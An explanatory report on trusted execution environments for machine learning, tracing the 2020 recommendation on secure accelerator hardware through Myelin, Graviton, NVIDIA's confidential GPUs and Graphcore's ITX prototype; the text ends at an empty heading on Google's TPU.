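# Joint Work by Industry and Academia on Secure Hardware for Machine Learning

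## The 2020 recommendation and the hardware it concerns

Secure hardware for machine learning consists of protections that chip makers build into processors to keep a computation private even from the people who run the machine. The main one is the trusted execution environment (TEE), which older texts call a "secure enclave". A TEE isolates part of a processor and its memory so that the machine's owner, operating system and hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) cannot read or alter the code and data inside. iPhones keep face recognition data in an isolated area of this kind, and servers use TEEs to protect whole programs. Confidential computing means running a computation inside a TEE that a remote party can check before trusting it.

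In April 2020, trusted execution environments (TEEs) existed on general-purpose chips, but machine learning was moving to accelerators, chips specialised for its arithmetic, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that industry and academia work together to develop hardware security features for accelerators, or to establish best practices for using secure hardware in machine learning, including the TEEs on general-purpose chips.

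This was the eighth of ten recommendations in a report on "verifiable claims", meaning statements about an AI system that outsiders can test against evidence. A company's promise to keep its users' data private is one such claim, but users usually have to take the company's word for it. Secure hardware would give them evidence they could check. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019, and its contributors include people from OpenAI, Google, Intel and many universities. According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author does not imply endorsement of the whole report, except for the corresponding authors, so the involvement of Intel and Google staff did not commit either company to building anything.

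### A hospital, a model and a rented machine

Suppose a hospital wants a second reading of its patients' scans. One company owns a diagnostic model and runs it on machines rented from a cloud company. All three parties have something to lose. *Trustworthy AI Inference Systems* (Cammarota, Schunter and colleagues, 2020) analyses this three-way arrangement, with medical records as one example, and assumes that the parties distrust one another and that any two may collude against the third.

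| Who | Fear | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | An administrator or intruder at the cloud company reads the scans while the machine is processing them | Isolation |
| Hospital | Someone with access to the building copies the scans from the memory chips | Memory encryption |
| Hospital | The machine has no genuine TEE, or runs a different program from the agreed one | Attestation |
| Hospital | The agreed program itself keeps or leaks the scans | Inspection of the program; a TEE alone does not help |
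| Model company | The cloud company copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produced | Isolation and memory encryption, after attestation |
| Cloud company | A customer's software attacks its machines or its other customers | The hypervisor's ordinary controls; a TEE is no substitute |

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages, so whoever controls the hypervisor can read the scans. A TEE prevents this by isolating the memory. Intel's TDX, for instance, puts a whole virtual machine inside the TEE, making it a confidential virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the two guarantees that the hardware then gives. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never possess, and it detects tampering,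 such as an attempt to restore an old copy of the memory or move data to a different address. Encryption also protects against a thief who bypasses the processor and reads the memory chips directly, since the chips hold only encrypted data.

None of this helps a hospital that cannot tell whether the distant machine has a TEE at all. Remote attestation supplies the check:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint, or measurement, of the firmware and software that it loads.
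2. It signs the measurement with a secret key that stays inside the chip.
3. The hospital verifies the signature and compares the measurement with reference values, which are the known-good fingerprints of the agreed software.
4. If they match, the hospital sends the key that decrypts its scans. If they do not, it sends nothing.

The model company can run the same check before it releases its weights. Attestation also has uses beyond secrecy. Brundage and colleagues point out that a customer could use it to confirm that a cloud service is running the model it advertises and not a weaker one to save money.

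All of this depends on the signing key and the small part of the chip that guards it, the root of trust. If an attacker extracts the key, a fake machine can produce a perfect attestation. In *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018) worked with SGX, an earlier Intel TEE whose root of trust consists of Intel, its private key and the keys it assigns to each processor. They concede that trusting Intel is "a strong assumption". The hospital in the example still has to trust the chip maker, even though it no longer has to trust the cloud company with its scans.

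How much protection the hospital gets also depends on the threat model, which states the attackers and attacks a design is meant to resist. Hynes and colleagues assume an attacker who is powerful in most respects. The attacker can read the machine's main memory, feed the program false answers from the operating system, and stop and restart it at will, but cannot see inside the CPU. They also assume that the machine's owner will not refuse to run the program and that everyone who contributes data does so honestly. Their system therefore does not defend against a cloud company that shuts the machine down or a clinic that submits corrupt records.

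Side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or traffic patterns, are harder to deal with because the attacker never touches the protected data. In one example from Hynes and colleagues, an attacker chooses inputs carefully and times the operation that picks the largest of several numbers, which can reveal the value of a secret one. In another, arithmetic on numbers very close to zero takes extra processor cycles, so counting the cycles exposes the number. They propose writing programs so that their use of memory, disk and network follows the same pattern regardless of the data. This adds less overhead to neural networks than one might expect, because most of their computation is large matrix multiplications, which already follow a fixed pattern.

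The fourth row of the table shows the most basic limit. The model company's program works on unencrypted scans inside the TEE, and attestation confirms which program is running but not whether it handles the scans safely. Someone has to read the code to check that. Hynes and colleagues therefore kept the trusted runtime of their system to about 1,500 lines, where a standard numerical library would have added more than 100,000. Cammarota and colleagues go further, arguing that a TEE is sufficient only occasionally and should be combined with cryptographic methods such as homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it.

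The objection to cryptography is that it is slow. In a comparison by Hynes and colleagues, the cryptographic system Gazelle classified 0.08 images per second, while their own TEE-based system classified 1,111 at the same accuracy. Cammarota and colleagues accept that TEEs perform several orders of magnitude better. A hospital that needs answers from a large model today therefore has little choice but to rely on the hardware.

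### Training inside a CPU's TEE

Brundage and colleagues illustrated the performance overhead of machine learning in a TEE with a single measurement from 2018 work by Hynes and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. Their system, Myelin, trains neural networks inside a CPU's TEE. The test trained ResNet-32, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small colour training images. One pass over the training images (an epoch) took 12.9 minutes with Myelin and 12.3 minutes on a CPU without protection, a difference of about 5%. Final accuracy was 90.8% with Myelin and 92.4% without.

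The loss of accuracy came from differential privacy, which Myelin applies in addition to the TEE. The 2020 report gives the two differences side by side, so a reader could easily attribute both to the TEE. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one record in its training data. When Hynes and colleagues switched the noise off and kept the TEE, ResNet-32 reached 92.4%, the same as the unprotected run. The effect was larger for a second network, VGG9, which reached 84.4% with the noise and 89.5% both with the TEE alone and with no protection.

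The 5% figure also doesn't isolate the time the TEE adds, because an epoch of ResNet-32 in the TEE without the noise took 11.4 minutes, less than the unprotected baseline. The experiment supports the narrower claim that training a small network in a CPU's TEE was practical in 2018 and took little extra time.

The training still ran on a CPU. In *Privacy Preserving ML*, a set of slides on the same work, Hynes called half a day to train a ResNet "emotionally unsatisfying" and noted that there were no TEEs for graphics processing units (GPUs) yet. A larger model would have taken far longer to train.

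### Why accelerators were the harder case

If the diagnostic model runs on an accelerator, the scans have to travel from the CPU over the link between the two chips and then sit in the accelerator's own memory. In 2020 both the link and that memory were outside the TEE, so the cloud company could read scans there that had been hidden from it on the CPU. Brundage and colleagues thought that most applications could avoid the problem by staying on ordinary chips, which were already in place and fast enough, but the most advanced models could not.

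(Their vocabulary differs a little from later usage. They grouped GPUs with CPUs as commodity hardware, on which researchers had already demonstrated machine learning in TEEs, and reserved "specialised" for chips such as TPUs. But they also asked for TEEs on GPUs to become more practical, and data-centre GPUs now count as accelerators.)

Brundage and colleagues expected the work to be difficult, mostly because of the cost. A TEE depends on the layout of the particular chip, so a maker has to invest again with every new design. Makers of general-purpose processors can spread that investment over large sales volumes. Accelerator generations can be short and production runs small, so fewer chips share the cost and the next investment comes sooner. Many accelerator developers were also smaller and had less money than established companies such as Intel and NVIDIA.

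The argument is plausible, though it included no cost figures. It is strongest for a start-up with one chip and a few customers, and weakest for NVIDIA, which could spread the expense over a very large business and later added confidential computing to its GPUs, beginning with the Hopper generation.

Brundage and colleagues also doubted that a TEE was the right form of protection for an accelerator. Accelerators have different architectures and use chip space differently, and their buyers may rank the dangers differently, for example by putting unauthorised access to user data above everything else. Some designs might need security features that nobody had yet invented. One possibility they found promising was a guarantee, backed by attestation, that a model will never leave a particular chip. In the hospital example, this would settle the model company's main worry, because the cloud company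 would hold the chip but could not copy the weights.

The second half of the recommendation was a fallback. If accelerators stayed unprotected, researchers and companies could still agree on how to use them safely. A CPU's TEE would hold the secrets and pass only part of the computation to the accelerator, in a way that preserved privacy and let the TEE verify the results. Researchers had already built such systems, including Slalom (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which paired a TEE with an untrusted GPU. In the comparison by Hynes and colleagues, Slalom classified 35.7 images per second with MobileNet, a compact image-recognition network, and Myelin classified 35.1 on a CPU alone. This result covers only one small network, but it doesn't suggest that the untrusted GPU added much speed. The fallback needed no new chips, but the software had to make up for the accelerator's missing protection.

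### Who "industry and academia" are

The recommendation names two partners, but at least five kinds of organisation do this work, and they can contribute quite different things.

University researchers build prototypes and look for flaws. Myelin, a typical example, is a working system with published measurements, and it runs on a chip that the university had no part in designing. Industrial research laboratories, such as Intel Labs and Microsoft Research, do similar work and often publish with universities. The paper by Cammarota and colleagues has authors from both of these laboratories and from six universities. Such a paper is good evidence of joint research but gives little indication of whether Intel or Microsoft will sell anything based on it.

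Product teams make that decision. They settle what goes into a chip before tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacture and changes become very expensive. Product teams at cloud companies also decide what customers can rent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes the confidential-computing services of Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as essentially collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators. One Google Cloud machine combines AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs, so three companies had to make their parts work together. This joint development takes place within industry and can go ahead without a university.

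Standards bodies get competing companies to agree on common formats and interfaces. Cammarota and colleagues saw a need for them in 2020, when the lack of standard TEE architectures made programming difficult. Public funders pay for research that no company has a reason to finance alone. Elsewhere in their report, Brundage and colleagues called on standards bodies to develop audit trails and on government funders to buy computing power for academics, but their recommendation on secure hardware mentions neither group. It also doesn't say who should convene the partners, although an appendix discusses how antitrust law applies to cooperation between competitors.

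At the end of 2026, NVIDIA is the established supplier of AI chips with confidential computing, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the feature on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Google announced a confidential TPU, the 8tx, in November, but *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, in Tom's Hardware, lists it as "coming soon", with no shipping date. AMD advertises secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs for its MI400 series.

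## Microsoft and NVIDIA: how confidential computing came to GPUs

Work on confidential GPUs began before the 2020 recommendation. Two researchers at Microsoft and one at the University of Lisbon published a design for a TEE on a GPU in October 2018. NVIDIA and Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, later tried out a partial version on NVIDIA's A100 GPU. NVIDIA released a full version on the next generation, the H100, as an early-access feature in July 2023. Its Blackwell GPUs later added encrypted links between GPUs. Most of the joint work was between Microsoft and NVIDIA, and each traces it to a different starting point.

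### Graviton, a design tested without a chip

Microsoft's work began with Graviton, which the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) credits with starting research on trusted execution for accelerators such as GPUs. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) aimed to fix a weakness in how a computer controls its GPU. The operating system controls the GPU through software called a driver, which assigns parts of the GPU's memory to each program. Anyone who controls the host machine also controls the driver. In the hospital example, an administrator at the cloud company could reassign the GPU memory holding the scans to the administrator's own program, even while the hospital's program ran safely in a CPU's TEE.

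Graviton takes this power away from the driver. The driver still proposes where to put things in memory, but it has to send each request to the GPU's command processor, the component that receives instructions from the CPU and passes them to the rest of the chip. The command processor keeps a record of who owns each 4-kilobyte page of protected memory and enforces four rules:

- One customer's page never becomes part of another customer's program.
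- Nobody can remap a page without authorisation from its owner.
- Software on the host cannot read the page over PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU.
- The GPU erases the page before another customer can use it.

The ownership record takes up about 12 megabytes on a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory. A hostile driver can still force the GPU to end a customer's work and reclaim the memory. The GPU wipes the pages before releasing them, so the attacker can interrupt the computation without seeing the data.

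The customer's program runs in a CPU's TEE and agrees on an encryption key with the command processor. The GPU proves its identity with a key that traces back to a secret burned into the chip at the factory. The program then encrypts the data and commands it sends. A counter prevents an attacker from dropping, repeating or reordering commands unnoticed.

To support Graviton, a GPU maker would have to change only the command processor and the controller for the PCIe link. The computing cores and the memory controller could stay the same, largely because Graviton does not encrypt the GPU's memory. Volos and colleagues reasoned that encryption would reduce memory capacity and bandwidth, which are precious on a GPU, and that a server GPU needs it less than a CPU does. A CPU's memory chips sit on the circuit board, and the copper tracks leading to them are easy to tap. A server GPU's memory is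 in the same package as the processor, connected by fine silicon links that an attacker could hardly reach even with the card in hand. NVIDIA later relied on the same reasoning.

The threat model excludes side channels and denial of service. In *Telekine*, a project at the University of Texas at Austin, Hunt, Jia and colleagues objected that proposals for GPU TEEs failed to deal with side channels, and they built an attack to show how serious the problem was.

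Volos and colleagues had no GPU with the features they proposed, and the command processors of existing GPUs are not programmable, so they emulated these features in software on two NVIDIA graphics cards, the GTX 780 and the GTX Titan Black. They implemented each new command as a series of ordinary commands that interrupted the CPU, which then made the checks and memory updates that a modified command processor would have made. This was slower than real hardware would be, because every update had to cross the PCIe link.

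They reported that training a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, the dataset also used to test Myelin, took 17% longer. The overhead was 26% for a program that prices financial options and 33% for a network trained on handwritten digits.

The 17% overhead is an estimate that assumes the command processor has its own decryption engine. In the emulated system, training on CIFAR-10 ran 53% slower, mostly because software had to decrypt each batch of commands. To estimate the overhead with a hardware engine, Volos and colleagues sent the commands unencrypted and inserted a delay based on published speeds for such hardware, about 30 nanoseconds per batch instead of 3 microseconds. The application also ran outside a CPU's TEE, so both figures exclude any overhead from the TEE. The results are good evidence that encrypting the traffic would add more overhead than isolating customers from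 one another, but weaker evidence of how fast a finished product would be.

A university took part in this first step. Stavros Volos and Kapil Vaswani worked at Microsoft Research, and Rodrigo Bruno worked at INESC-ID and Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. The paper doesn't separate their contributions. None of the three worked for NVIDIA, and they built the prototype with open-source drivers.

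At about the same time, *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019), from KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University, proposed another way of isolating GPU work from a hostile operating system. According to the 2024 survey, this design also leaves data in the GPU's memory unencrypted. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) criticized many proposals for needing hardware changes with a long lead time, and offered a TEE built in software instead. The almost five years between the Graviton paper and early access on the H100 support their criticism.

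### What Microsoft asked of a GPU

Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* presents Graviton as part of the research group's vision and lists five capabilities that a confidential GPU needs. The table lists these capabilities with the problems they address and the NVIDIA GPUs that first provided them.

| Capability | What can go wrong without it | First NVIDIA GPU to provide it |
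|---|---|---|
| A mode that isolates the GPU's memory and other sensitive state from the host | The host reads the scans while the GPU is working on them | A100 in part, H100 more fully |
| A root of trust on the chip that can attest to the GPU's firmware | The host supplies a GPU with outdated, malicious or misconfigured firmware | A100 |
| A driver that checks the attestation and encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU | Someone taps or alters the data on the PCIe link | A100 |
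| Encryption on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs | Someone taps the link when a model runs on several GPUs | Blackwell |
| Support in the operating system and hypervisor for attaching a GPU to a CPU's TEE | A confidential virtual machine has no safe way to use the GPU | H100; unclear for the A100 preview |

Microsoft also specified that the protection must not slow the GPU down much, make it run hotter or require significant changes to the chip's design, and that the Azure host must keep enough control to administer the device.

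This last condition is in tension with the first capability in the table. Azure rents a GPU to one customer after another, and between customers it has to reset the device, update its firmware and check that it is healthy. A GPU that gave the host no access would be very private but impossible to run in a data centre, so somebody has to go through the chip's controls and decide which ones the host can safely use.

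The constraints also reflect the interests of chip makers and cloud companies. A chip maker sells the same GPU to many customers who don't need confidential mode and won't accept a slower product to get it. A cloud company needs to keep its machines manageable. Microsoft had a commercial reason to pursue the work. Its catalogue entry for *Graviton* (2018) places the paper in a project called Confidential AI, which aims to make Azure the most trustworthy cloud platform for AI. The project's page dates from May 2020, a month after the recommendation.

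### The A100 and a circuit made for films

NVIDIA's engineers give a different starting point, which is their GPUs' copy protection for Hollywood films. To stop anyone from copying the decoded picture, the GPU keeps it in a special area of memory. If any part of the chip reads from this area and then tries to write elsewhere, the hardware raises a fault. The one exception is a secured display engine, which sends the picture to the screen. When confidential computing emerged, a few people at NVIDIA asked whether they could use this protection, or something like it, for customers' data.

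They realised that the Ampere generation of GPUs, which includes the A100, already had the components for a partial version. With new firmware, the GPU could set aside an area of memory for protected computation under a similar rule. Only SEC2, a small security processor on the GPU, could move data out of the area, and it would encrypt the data first. NVIDIA called the feature Ampere Protected Memory (APM).

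According to Microsoft, the driver requests an attestation report from the GPU at startup and checks that the GPU is genuine and runs known firmware. The driver and SEC2 then agree on a session key. The GPU cannot read memory inside the CPU's TEE, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in ordinary memory outside the TEE. SEC2 decrypts it and copies it into the protected area, where the GPU's cores can work on it unencrypted.

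APM met only part of what confidential computing needs. It kept data confidential but not code, and it guaranteed the integrity of neither. An attacker could not read the data but might be able to see the program that processed it, or interfere with the computation so that it gave wrong answers. The likely reason is that the circuitry, which restricted where data could go after the GPU read it, was originally designed to protect films. Film protection has to stop a decoded picture from leaving the GPU, but it does not need to hide the decoding program, and it matters little if someone spoils the picture on their own screen.

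In the hospital example, APM would keep the scans secret, and the model's weights as well, because the GPU handles weights as data. It would not assure the hospital that the model had produced the diagnosis.

Even so, the A100 gave both companies something to test before a more complete chip existed. NVIDIA built a proof of concept and worked with Microsoft to offer it on Azure as a private preview, asking users to try it and report back. Microsoft said in its announcement it had worked closely with NVIDIA over the previous year to bring the A100 into Azure's confidential-computing service. Each virtual machine could have up to four A100s. Microsoft named Bosch and the Royal Bank of Canada among its partners.

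It is unclear how completely the preview protected the CPU side. Microsoft's technical account places the driver in a CPU's TEE, but the announcement describes "trusted VMs" with secure boot and a virtual security chip, and does not name AMD SEV-SNP or any other CPU TEE. Secure boot checks the software a machine loads, but does not by itself stop the hypervisor from reading the machine's memory.

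### How the H100's confidential mode works

Firmware alone could not close the gaps in APM, so NVIDIA's confidential-computing engineers asked for new hardware features in the H100. By their own account, they asked late in the chip's hardware development, though they don't say how close it was to tape-out, and the company's teams worked together to find a way to add them. Existing circuitry had already let NVIDIA try out the idea cheaply, whereas Brundage and colleagues had worried about the cost of adding security to each new design.

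*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) sets three goals: the host must not be able to read a customer's data or code, the host must not be able to alter them, and a device that taps the PCIe link or the CPU's memory must not reveal them. In practice, the GPU goes through the following steps.

1. **Reset and erase.** The host's administrator switches confidential mode on and resets the GPU. During the reset, the GPU locks its memory until it has erased what the previous user left there, along with the contents of its registers (the small stores that hold settings and intermediate values). This guards against "cold boot" attacks, which recover data that survives a restart.

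2. **Secure boot.** As it starts, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and refuses to run anything that fails. These checks depend on a root of trust inside the chip. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 and destroys every other copy during manufacture.

3. **Measured boot.** The GPU also takes fingerprints of its firmware and important settings for use in attestation. Measuring every register and all of the memory would have given a fuller picture, but NVIDIA's engineers found this impractical, because there were too many values to record and it was too hard to work out what each one should be. They chose to measure selected high-value registers instead.

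4. **Protected memory.** The GPU divides its memory into a protected and an unprotected region. The customer's data and programs go into the protected one, which NVIDIA calls the compute protected region. Any engine on the chip that handles them can write outside the region only if the hardware encrypts what it writes.

5. **Firewalls.** A firewall on PCIe stops the CPU from reaching the protected region and most of the GPU's registers. Another on NVLink stops other GPUs from reaching the protected region.

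6. **Restricted controls.** A new circuit, the BAR0 decoupler, gives the host a limited view of the registers. The host can still manage the GPU but cannot touch the settings that would weaken its protection. The GPU also disables its debugging port and its performance counters, which could leak information about a customer's work. The server's maintenance processor, through which technicians can normally inspect almost everything, sees only general information about the card's health.

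7. **Key exchange.** The NVIDIA driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine. It and the GPU perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties can arrive at the same secret key over a line that others can read. The driver also collects the attestation report, and the customer verifies it before the GPU accepts any work.

8. **Encrypted staging.** The CPU's TEE does not let the GPU read its memory directly. The driver therefore encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area known as a bounce buffer, which the host can see but not decipher. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and stores it in the protected region. Results return by the same route. Both sides count the messages, so an attacker who records one and sends it again will cause an error.

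Once the data has arrived, the GPU processes it unencrypted at full speed. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stack of memory chips inside the package, is also unencrypted. NVIDIA's engineers consider it secure against common physical attack tools, as Volos and colleagues had argued in 2018. Leaving data unencrypted inside the GPU does much to meet Microsoft's condition on performance, since the slowdown mainly affects traffic between the CPU and the GPU (a later section gives measurements). The BAR0 decoupler addresses the condition on administration.

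Leaving HBM unencrypted narrows the threat model. Nertney lists software attacks, basic physical attacks, and attempts to replay old data or restore old firmware as threats that the H100 should withstand. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are out of scope. The H100 should therefore protect the hospital from an administrator who controls the hypervisor and from a thief who taps the PCIe link, but not necessarily from an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory who opens the GPU's package.

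Graviton and the H100 both treat the memory in the GPU package as trusted, divide it into regions, encrypt traffic over PCIe and base attestation on a secret inside the chip. But NVIDIA's account of the H100 does not include Graviton's central idea, a command processor that tracks the owner of every page. Graviton also treats the driver as untrusted and protects customers who share a GPU, whereas NVIDIA puts the driver inside the TEE and assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine.

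CPU makers probably made this simpler arrangement possible. Intel SGX, the TEE that Volos and colleagues had in mind, protects a single program, so the driver has to stay outside. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect an entire virtual machine, which can include the driver. The H100 therefore shouldn't be called an implementation of Graviton. Microsoft's research is stronger evidence of what a large customer wanted than of the origin of NVIDIA's circuit design.

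Nertney advised developers to use early versions only with "representative data and code", because those versions might not support everything the document described. NVIDIA's engineers wanted to improve performance and allow time for security problems to surface before general release, which followed in February 2024.

Some of the 2023 plans changed. Nertney had described a mode in which several virtual machines would share one H100, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) listed only modes that assign whole GPUs to a virtual machine.

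Encryption between GPUs is the more important case. The 2023 document named NVLink and PCIe as links that an attacker might tap, and stated that the H100 had encryption engines on all paths into and out of the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur's version of the passage mentions only PCIe, and they acknowledge that when eight Hopper GPUs work together in a mode called Protected PCIe, the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. A customer whose model needed several H100s could therefore keep the hypervisor out, but had to trust that nobody would tap the links inside the server.

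### What Blackwell added

Blackwell filled the gap in Microsoft's list. It encrypts NVLink connections, and Nertney and Mandakolathur state that a confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs. This matters because many large language models are too big for one GPU.

Blackwell's other addition is support for two industry standards, TDISP and IDE, which can save time by making it unnecessary to copy everything through the shared bounce buffer. TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device such as a GPU into its TEE, after which the GPU can access the machine's protected memory directly. IDE encrypts the data as it crosses the PCIe link. NVIDIA calls this arrangement TEE-I/O and says Blackwell is the industry's first GPU capable of it.

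The GPU, the CPU and any switch between them must all support the standards. NVIDIA therefore could not finish this improvement alone, whereas it could add encryption to its own link by itself.

Software support also lagged behind the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, dated August 2025, describes the eight-GPU mode as supported, but according to the release notes NVIDIA (2025) published that month, each confidential virtual machine could use only one Blackwell GPU. The notes also list the older bounce-buffer method for the B200, a data-centre model, and state that the GPU cannot yet replace its encryption keys during use. NVIDIA has since described confidential computing across up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 systems, with NVLink encryption, and published benchmark results for the B300. Buyers should therefore check which software release supports a feature, since the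 architecture documents alone can give the wrong impression.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues write in the ETH Zurich study *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that the B100, another Blackwell GPU, adds encryption for both NVLink and HBM. They cite no source for this and could not test it, because no cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time.

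NVIDIA's documents support the claim about NVLink but not the one about HBM. The 2025 white paper lists NVLink encryption as an addition and does not mention HBM encryption. The release notes describe memory encryption on one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, whose memory chips are external to the GPU. The B200 entry has no such description. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor in the field, lists HBM among the parts that confidential computing leaves unencrypted on current systems.

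Most likely, the B200 leaves its HBM unencrypted, as the H100 does, and Chrapek and colleagues are mistaken. This conclusion rests partly on an omission, since NVIDIA's documents do not explicitly rule out HBM encryption on the B200. But it fits the reasoning behind Graviton, with NVIDIA encrypting memory that an attacker can reach on the circuit board and trusting memory inside the package.

The next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing from a single server to a whole rack of connected GPUs, according to NVIDIA.

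### Who did what, and what stayed private

Microsoft Research contributed the early design, the requirements and part of the work on the Azure virtual machines. Azure supplied the cloud service, the preview and its first users. NVIDIA designed and built the GPUs, wrote the firmware and driver, and runs the service that confirms each GPU's identity. The project also depended on AMD and Intel, whose CPUs provide the TEE that the GPU joins.

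*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside analysis of NVIDIA's design, finds that a controller made by Microchip, a smaller supplier, helps anchor the GPU's secure boot. H100 customers therefore rely on more companies than the two named in the announcements.

Academic involvement was slight. Bruno was one of three authors on the first paper, but Microsoft names only NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and Azure in describing the collaboration that brought NVIDIA's GPUs to Azure. Universities kept publishing rival designs and criticism, which NVIDIA's engineers may well have read, but the engineers don't credit any university in their account of the H100. The Graviton paper's acknowledgements don't mention a public funder. If the 2020 recommendation meant that academics should help decide what goes into an accelerator, this case met it only at the paper-design stage.

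The decisions that turned a design into a product were made in private. Microsoft and NVIDIA both describe a close collaboration, but their accounts leave out who paid for the work, what Microsoft requested for the H100 in particular, and which requests NVIDIA turned down. They also omit what users of the A100 preview said and whether any of it changed the H100. By the time the preview began, the H100's hardware may already have been too far along for feedback to change anything but the software.

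Much of the technical detail stayed private too. NVIDIA published overviews of the H100's protections, but outside researchers had to piece together how its internal processors start up and derive their keys, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* does. Blackwell has raised similar questions. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user asked for detailed documentation and was told that the link has its own encryption hardware and runs at close to full speed, but the thread includes a later request for more information.

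## Graphcore's secure training chip and Google's confidential TPU

Two of Graviton's three authors, Kapil Vaswani and Stavros Volos, later worked on a TEE that, unlike Graviton, was built into a chip. This was the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), an accelerator from the British company Graphcore. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), a set of additions that give the IPU its own TEE. All twelve authors worked at Microsoft or Graphcore during the project, so this was a collaboration between two companies, with no university involved.

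The recommendation that Brundage and colleagues published in April 2020 cannot have prompted this work, because a development board with ITX existed by May. Graphcore taped out the chip, the GC200, that same year.

### Why ITX can do without a CPU TEE

NVIDIA's H100 needs a TEE in the CPU because the driver that controls the GPU has to run somewhere safe. ITX does not need one because an IPU's whole computation is fixed in the program file before it runs, whereas a GPU takes instructions from software on the host throughout the computation. The compiler decides in advance which of the IPU's 1,472 small cores does which piece of arithmetic, when data moves between them, and when each core fetches more data from the host. If the IPU can confirm that it has loaded the right file and can reject altered data, the host can interfere only by stopping the job.

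Each core has its own memory on the chip, about 900 megabytes across all cores. Data is unencrypted there but encrypted everywhere else, including on the PCIe link and in the host's memory.

The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the same board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). When it first starts, it generates a random secret and blocks all later firmware from reading it, so that even the manufacturer never learns it. (With the H100, customers have to trust NVIDIA to destroy its copies of the key.) The CCU derives its signing keys from this secret and from fingerprints of its firmware. Changing the firmware therefore changes the signing key, so altered firmware cannot sign reports with the original's key.

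### How several hospitals could train one model

Suppose three hospitals want to train a diagnostic model together on a rented IPU. None of them wants to show its scans to the others, the company that designed the model or the cloud company. With ITX, they would proceed as follows.

1. **Agree on the program.** The model company writes the training script. Every party reads it, compiles it on its own machine and confirms that the results match. The compiler also produces a manifest, which sets out how to run the job and who may receive the trained model.
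2. **Encrypt and upload.** Each hospital encrypts its scans with its own key before they leave the building. The model company does the same with the program and the starting weights.
3. **Lock the chip.** The CCU puts the IPU into a trusted mode that shuts the host out of its memory and settings. It then erases the memory and measures the settings.
4. **Attest.** The CCU signs a report that covers the settings, the manifest and the identity of every party. Each party checks it.
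5. **Release the keys.** A hospital that is satisfied sends its key to the CCU over an encrypted channel. It can then go offline.
6. **Train.** The IPU fetches the encrypted scans from the host. Encryption engines between the PCIe link and the cores decrypt each piece and check that nobody has altered it.
7. **Return the model.** The IPU encrypts the trained model with a key available only to the recipients that the manifest names.

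The data travels in frames of up to one kilobyte. Each frame starts with a number that must never occur twice under the same key and ends with a tag that reveals tampering. The compiler derives the number from the identity of the data stream and the frame's position in it. If a hostile host resends frame 39 when a core is due to receive frame 40, the numbers do not match and the attack fails.

ITX aims to make the trained model bit-for-bit identical to one trained with no attacker present. NVIDIA's partial version on the A100 did not guarantee this. ITX also gives each job the whole IPU, so no other customer can run a program beside it and monitor side channels.

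As with Myelin, the parties still have to trust each other to supply honest data. They also have to read the script, which could deter a model company that considers its training method a trade secret, even though its weights stay encrypted.

Someone with physical access to the prototype's board could also tap the connection between the CCU and the IPU, or the unencrypted links between IPUs. Vaswani and colleagues attribute both problems to the prototype's constraints, and propose moving the root of trust onto the IPU and adding encryption engines to the links. The threat model mostly excludes timing attacks, power analysis and physical probing of the chip.

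### What the prototype achieved

Graviton's results came from emulation, whereas ITX ran on a chip that TSMC manufactured on its 7-nanometre process. The extensions take up less than 1% of the chip and leave the computing cores and memory unchanged. In tests of standard neural-network training on a development board, ITX reduced performance by less than 5% compared with the same IPU without protection. It was up to 17 times faster than confidential computing on CPUs with AMD SEV-SNP.

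The 5% figure is more informative because it compares runs on the same hardware. Most of the 17-fold advantage probably comes from comparing an accelerator with CPUs, which are slow at training with or without a TEE. A comparison with a confidential GPU would be more useful to a buyer today, but the H100 was not available when Microsoft and Graphcore ran their first tests in 2020.

Vaswani and colleagues call their prototype the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing. They describe the support as experimental, and in 2023, three years after tape-out, they wrote that "significant work remains" before production. It is unclear whether Graphcore ever finished that work or whether any customer used ITX. The security features take up little chip area, which is encouraging for anyone worried about their cost, but chip area was evidently not the main obstacle to making ITX a product.

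### Google's TPU 8tx

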